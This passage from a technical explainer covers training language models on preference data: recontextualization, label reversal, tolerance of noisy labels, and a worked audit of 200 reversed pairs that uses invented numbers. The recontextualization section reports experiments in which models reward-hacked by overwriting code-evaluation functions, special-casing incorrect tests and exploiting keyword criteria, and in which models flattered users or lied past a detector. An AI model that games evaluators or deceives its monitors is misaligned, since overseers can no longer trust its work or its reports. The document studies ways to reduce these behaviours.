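|---|---|---|
| Label reversal | The dishonest one | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | Whatever dishonest responses the data contains | Yes |
| Recontextualization | Whatever the model wrote when told to be honest | Usually not |

The purpose is to make the model behave well whatever the instruction. If the model behaves well, it learns to do so even when the prompt allows misbehaviour. If it misbehaves and the flawed reward scores this highly, it at least learns from an example in which the user had allowed the misbehaviour, as with inoculation.

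Azarbal and colleagues report that recontextualization prevented models from overfitting evaluation criteria, writing special cases to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the functions that evaluate their code and becoming sycophantic. In the sycophancy experiment, the reward favoured both good answers and flattery. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with recontextualization flattered less than one trained the ordinary way, and its answers were about as good.

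The effect depends on whether the training prompt is more or less permissive than the prompt used to write the responses. In an experiment with easily gamed criteria, such as counting keywords, using the same prompt for writing and training made GPT-4.1-mini exploit the criteria more, even when that prompt discouraged it. Exploitation fell only when the training prompt was more permissive than the writing prompt. It rose sharply when the model wrote responses under a prompt that encouraged exploitation and then trained without that encouragement. This last arrangement can teach a model to exploit the criteria even if every response it trains on is labelled correctly.

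An experiment on lying gave less clear results. The reward penalised only the lies that a detector caught. When the detector caught 70% of lies, recontextualization led to less deception than ordinary training. But the researchers later found that a quirk of their training algorithm had contributed to this result, because many of the relabelled examples had no effect on the model. Random prompts also did about as well. When the detector caught 95% of lies, recontextualization did slightly worse than ordinary training. Ordinary training reduced the deception rate from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization reduced it to 6.0%. The average reward, counting every deceptive response as zero, was 1.90 for ordinary training and 1.71 for recontextualization. Recontextualization may therefore be the worse choice for a developer with accurate labels.

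Recontextualization can also make models worse at following instructions. In the experiment on lying, 25% of the model's responses were deceptive at the start, but all of its responses were paired with an instruction to lie during training. The model could learn from this to ignore what the prompt asks for. In that experiment, general instruction following was worse than with ordinary training when the detector was weak, but not when it was strong. With GPT-4.1-mini, ordinary training improved instruction following, while recontextualization improved it less or slightly reduced it.

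Models trained this way are also less likely to misbehave when asked to. This is useful if nobody should get a dishonest answer, but a developer debugging a coding test may need the model to try to cheat on it.

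## How accurate must manufactured labels be, and how can faults be caught?

Training can succeed even when many labels are wrong, depending on which ones. *Random errors* are equally likely on every pair, as when a contractor sometimes presses the wrong key. *Systematic errors* fall on one kind of pair, as when a developer reverses the label on every pair that contains a false explanation. With enough pairs, random errors average out, but the model learns the systematic ones. Two datasets whose labels are both 80% correct can therefore produce models that learn different things.

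### What random errors cost

Suppose that response A should beat response B with probability $p$, and that a fraction $e$ of all labels is reversed at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes $\tilde p = (1-e)p + e(1-p)$, and its distance from an even split is

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

Reversing a random fraction $e$ of the labels multiplies the average signal by $1-2e$. If A is better in all of 100 pairs and 20% of the labels are reversed, 80 labels favour A and 20 favour B. The net signal falls from 100 labels to 60 but still favours A, as it would at any error rate below one half.

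More pairs can make up for the loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) adapts the DPO loss to a known rate of random errors. For a simplified class of models with $d$ parameters, trained on $n$ pairs, it proves that the estimation error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Keeping this bound constant takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs.

| Labels reversed at random | Signal left | Pairs needed |
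|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 0.60 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.40 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 times |
| 46% | 0.08 | 156 times |

The last row corresponds to RLCD's lowest measured label accuracy, 54%, if we assume that measurement is accurate and the errors are random.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) reach a similar conclusion for DPO and related methods. They prove that a model can rank new pairs almost perfectly despite random errors if the data is plentiful and the two kinds of example it has to tell apart are well separated. The tolerable error rate approaches 50% as the dataset grows. Training on real data may require this tolerance. Im and Li cite estimates that over 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public human preference dataset, are noise.

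Wrong labels can damage a reward model in ways that its accuracy doesn't show. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping up to half of the labels. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank, which accuracy did not reveal. For DeBERTa, the gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger Gemma 2, when 33% were. Once half were swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, yet the model still tended to score longer responses higher, with a correlation of 0.39 between length and score, up from 0.16 with the original labels.

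### Errors that fall on one kind of pair

Suppose a developer takes 1,000 labels made under the instruction "briefly" and reverses them all for "at length". In 800 pairs both explanations are correct, like A and B in the photosynthesis example. In the other 200 the longer explanation is false, like C. The table compares the reversed labels with a dataset that has 20% random errors.

| Source of errors | 800 pairs like A and B | 200 pairs like A and C |
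|---|---|---|
| Random | 640 right, 160 wrong (signal 0.6) | 160 right, 40 wrong (signal 0.6) |
| Reversal | 800 right (signal 1) | 200 wrong (signal −1) |

Both datasets are 80% correct. With ten times as many pairs, the random errors would matter less, but the reversed dataset would contain 2,000 labels in favour of false explanations instead of 200. These reversed pairs would not teach the model that truth matters, though it might learn that from other data, such as pairs like B and C, which have the same length.

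*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same problem in human labels and notes that larger datasets don't reliably prevent a model from amplifying a bias. Even a small bias affects the scores. If raters should be evenly split between two responses but 53% favour one, the Bradley–Terry model scores that response $\log(0.53/0.47)$, or about 0.12, higher than the other, when the two should be equal. Reinforcement learning can then make the bias more visible in the model's writing.

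### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

The DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(z)$ for a chosen response that leads by $z$, grows without limit as the model disagrees more strongly with a label, so a few wrong labels can have a large effect. Symmetric Preference Optimization, or SymPO, replaces it with a loss $\ell$ for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is always the same number $K$. One example is $\ell(z) = \sigma(-z)$, with $K = 1$. If a fraction $e$ of the labels is reversed, the average loss becomes

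$$(1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\,\ell(z) + eK$$

The last term is constant, so random errors weaken the loss without changing which model minimises it.

*On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to prove that SymPO improves a model despite wrong labels. The proof assumes unlimited data and an error rate that is below one half and the same for every pair. The error rate may still depend on whether the better response comes first or second, because swapping the responses also swaps the label and such errors average out to a single rate. SymPO recovers the ranking of responses but not how much better one is than another.

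Nishimori and colleagues (2025 preprint) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with labels from GPT-4. When they reversed 40% of the labels at random, the model's win rate against reference responses fell from 60.3% to 55.5% with DPO, and from 63.3% to 60.7% with SymPO. SymPO was already ahead without the added errors, so only part of its final lead reflects better tolerance of them. The drop for DPO was fairly small, but *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier report that a 10% increase in reversed labels can lower the win rate by 30%.

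Xu and colleagues developed Flipping-Aware DPO, which lets the chance of a wrong label differ between pairs. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability $p$ of being better, and the label on pair $x$ has a probability $\varepsilon_x$ of being reversed, the loss is

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big]$$

A small additional model predicts $\varepsilon_x$ from the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their DPO scores. A pair with $\varepsilon_x = 0.5$ has no effect on training, and above 0.5 training favors the response labeled as worse.

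To test this, Xu and colleagues reversed labels using a rule based on the same kinds of features. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model then picked the right response on unaltered UltraFeedback pairs. Robust DPO, the method from *Provably Robust DPO*, assumes a single error rate for all pairs.

| Method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
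| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Flipping-Aware DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

These errors followed a pattern that the method was built to detect. Xu and colleagues made the test harder by letting the method use only length when they had reversed labels, but a real fault might depend on something that none of the method's features measure.

The loss is also ambiguous. It is the same for $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_x = 0.1$ as for $p = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_x = 0.9$, since both put 0.82 inside the brackets, so the labels alone aren't enough to tell a good model trained on mostly correct labels from a bad model trained on mostly reversed ones. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model learns the right preferences if the error predictor is accurate, and that the error predictor converges if the language model is accurate. In practice, they train the error predictor first, using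 what the language model has learned early in training. On another dataset with 20% of labels reversed, accuracy was 97–99% with this warm-up and 77–85% without it.

### Do inverted instructions meet these assumptions?

Some errors in reversed labels are close to random, such as slips by the person who made the original comparison, but the errors caused by inversion itself are not. A reversed label is wrong when the winner's lead in shared quality outweighs its weighted lead in the attribute, so the error rate is near 0% for pairs like A and B and near 100% for pairs like A and C. This violates both of SymPO's conditions on errors. For pairs like A and C, the factor $1-2e$ is near −1, and SymPO learns the wrong preference, as DPO does.

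Flipping-Aware DPO allows for such variation, but its features may not capture the cause. In both pairs, the responses are 40 and 300 words long, so a predictor that uses only length must give the two labels the same chance of being wrong. The other features might distinguish them if the language model already assigns the false explanation a low probability. A developer could also add a fact-checker's score as a feature, but would still need some human-checked labels to resolve the ambiguity in the loss.

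Contrastive prompts can cause milder errors. In the normal model used earlier to analyse RLCD, labels are less reliable when the two responses are similar, but they are never more likely to be wrong than right. This variation in reliability violates SymPO's assumption of a single error rate, which Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, but it doesn't reverse the preference for any kind of pair.

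### How different should the two responses be?

Larger differences between responses make labels more reliable, but they don't always make better training data. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model score responses from 0 to 9 and used the resulting pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO. Pairs in which the chosen response led by 2 or 3 points gave the best results. The average benchmark score was 1.3 points lower when the lead was 1 and 5.4 points lower when it was 4 or more. The quality of the chosen response mattered even more. Among pairs with similar leads, the benchmark average was 9.35 points higher when the chosen responses scored 8 or 9 than when they scored 6 or less.

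Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, reached a different conclusion about large leads. They generated 48,000 prompts, each with four to six requirements that a program could check, such as a maximum word length or a one-sentence summary at the end. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on pairs of responses that met different numbers of requirements. The table shows the model's scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, after training on prompts with four requirements.

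| Requirements met by the chosen response | Requirements met by the rejected response | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 79.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 77.4% |
| 4 | 3 | 74.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 79.0% |

Pairs worked better when the chosen response beat the rejected one by a larger margin, and the size of that margin mattered more than whether the chosen response was perfect. Mixing pairs with large and small margins sometimes worked better still. Pairs that began with the same text and diverged later had a slight advantage overall, and their results varied less when the margin was small.

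The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted specific requirements in responses that all came from one model, whereas He and colleagues scored overall quality across many models. In the second study, a response that trailed by four points could be worse in several ways at once and easy to reject for superficial reasons.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that the two responses should differ in as few irrelevant ways as possible. They had GPT-4 Turbo improve a Llama model's answers with small edits. The original and edited answers shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own answer. The dataset of edited answers gave the best results of the four they tested. Such pairs also suit label reversal if the edit changes the requested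 attribute.

The source of the responses can also be an irrelevant difference. When the chosen and rejected responses each included some from the trained model and some from other models, He and colleagues measured an average score of 29.4 over three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.4 when the model's own responses were always chosen, and to 15.9 when they were always rejected. The researchers suspect that the model learned superficial signs of which model wrote each response, and that always rejecting its own responses also made its outputs less likely.

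### Testing a batch of 200 pairs

This procedure is a synthesis, not a published protocol, and its numbers are invented. A developer has 200 pairs of explanations labelled for the instruction "briefly", with the shorter explanation chosen in each pair. Reversing the labels for "at length" makes the longer explanation the chosen one in every pair.

The developer first draws 100 pairs at random and has people judge them under each instruction on separate occasions, with "neither" allowed as an answer. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, points out that preference labels have no ground truth and recommends building a dataset in which people have verified some of the labels.

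| Winner under "briefly" | Winner under "at length" | Pairs | Reversed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | Longer | 68 | Right |
| Longer | Longer | 2 | Right, but the original label was wrong |
| Shorter | Shorter | 14 | Wrong |
| Longer | Shorter | 3 | Wrong |
| Shorter | Neither | 13 | No basis for a label |

The reversed label is right for 70 pairs, wrong for 17 and baseless for 13. If the batch represents a much larger dataset, the true share of wrong labels is probably between 11% and 26%.

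Next, the developer reads the pairs in which the same response won twice and looks for a common cause. In 12 of the 14 pairs where the shorter response won both times, the longer one contains a factual error. The developer then sorts the whole sample by whether the longer response contains a factual error. The net signal is the number of right labels minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of pairs. Without ties, it equals $1-2e$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong.

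| Longer response | Right | Wrong | No basis | Net signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a factual error (15 pairs) | 2 | 12 | 1 | −0.67 |
| No factual error (85 pairs) | 68 | 5 | 12 | 0.74 |

The net signal for the whole sample looks good at 0.53, even though one group of pairs teaches the wrong preference. More data would help with the 85 pairs but not with the 15.

The developer also tries to predict the labels from surface features. Length predicts all the reversed labels, but only 70 of the 87 verdicts (80%) in which people had a preference under "at length". A reward model that learned "longer is better" would therefore disagree with those verdicts about a fifth of the time. Other features to test include those that *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) measured, such as the share of distinct words in a response and a model's rating of how much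 the response flatters the user. The developer should test each instruction separately because, when the two are combined, every response is chosen once and rejected once, so no feature of the response alone could predict the label.

A comparison with a model judge shows whether reversal is worth using. Suppose a judge labels the same pairs under "at length" and agrees with people on 78 of the 87 verdicts, compared with 70 for the reversed labels. The judge is better overall, but the developer should also check its accuracy on the pairs with factual errors. *ROPO* (2024) cautions that a model used to filter preference data may get the direction of a preference wrong in some domains. The developer can also train one reward model on the reversed labels and another on the judge's labels, then compare both with human verdicts held out of training. *Clean First, Align Later* similarly evaluates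 cleaning methods by training models on the cleaned data.

Finally, the developer repairs the batch. In the sample, the developer keeps the 70 right labels, changes the 17 wrong ones to match the human verdicts, and drops the 13 baseless ones. The other 100 pairs have no human verdicts, so the developer runs a fact-checker and drops the 14 pairs in which it finds an error in the longer response. If the checker missed none of these errors, about 5 of the remaining 86 labels will be wrong and 12 baseless. The final dataset has 173 labels, of which about 17 are wrong or baseless, compared with about 60 of the original 200.

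Relabelling the 17 wrong pairs is better than dropping them, because they are the only examples in which the shorter response wins under "at length". Once they are relabelled, length predicts 156 of the 173 labels, or 90%. If they were dropped, length would still predict all 156 remaining labels, and the model could fit them using length alone.
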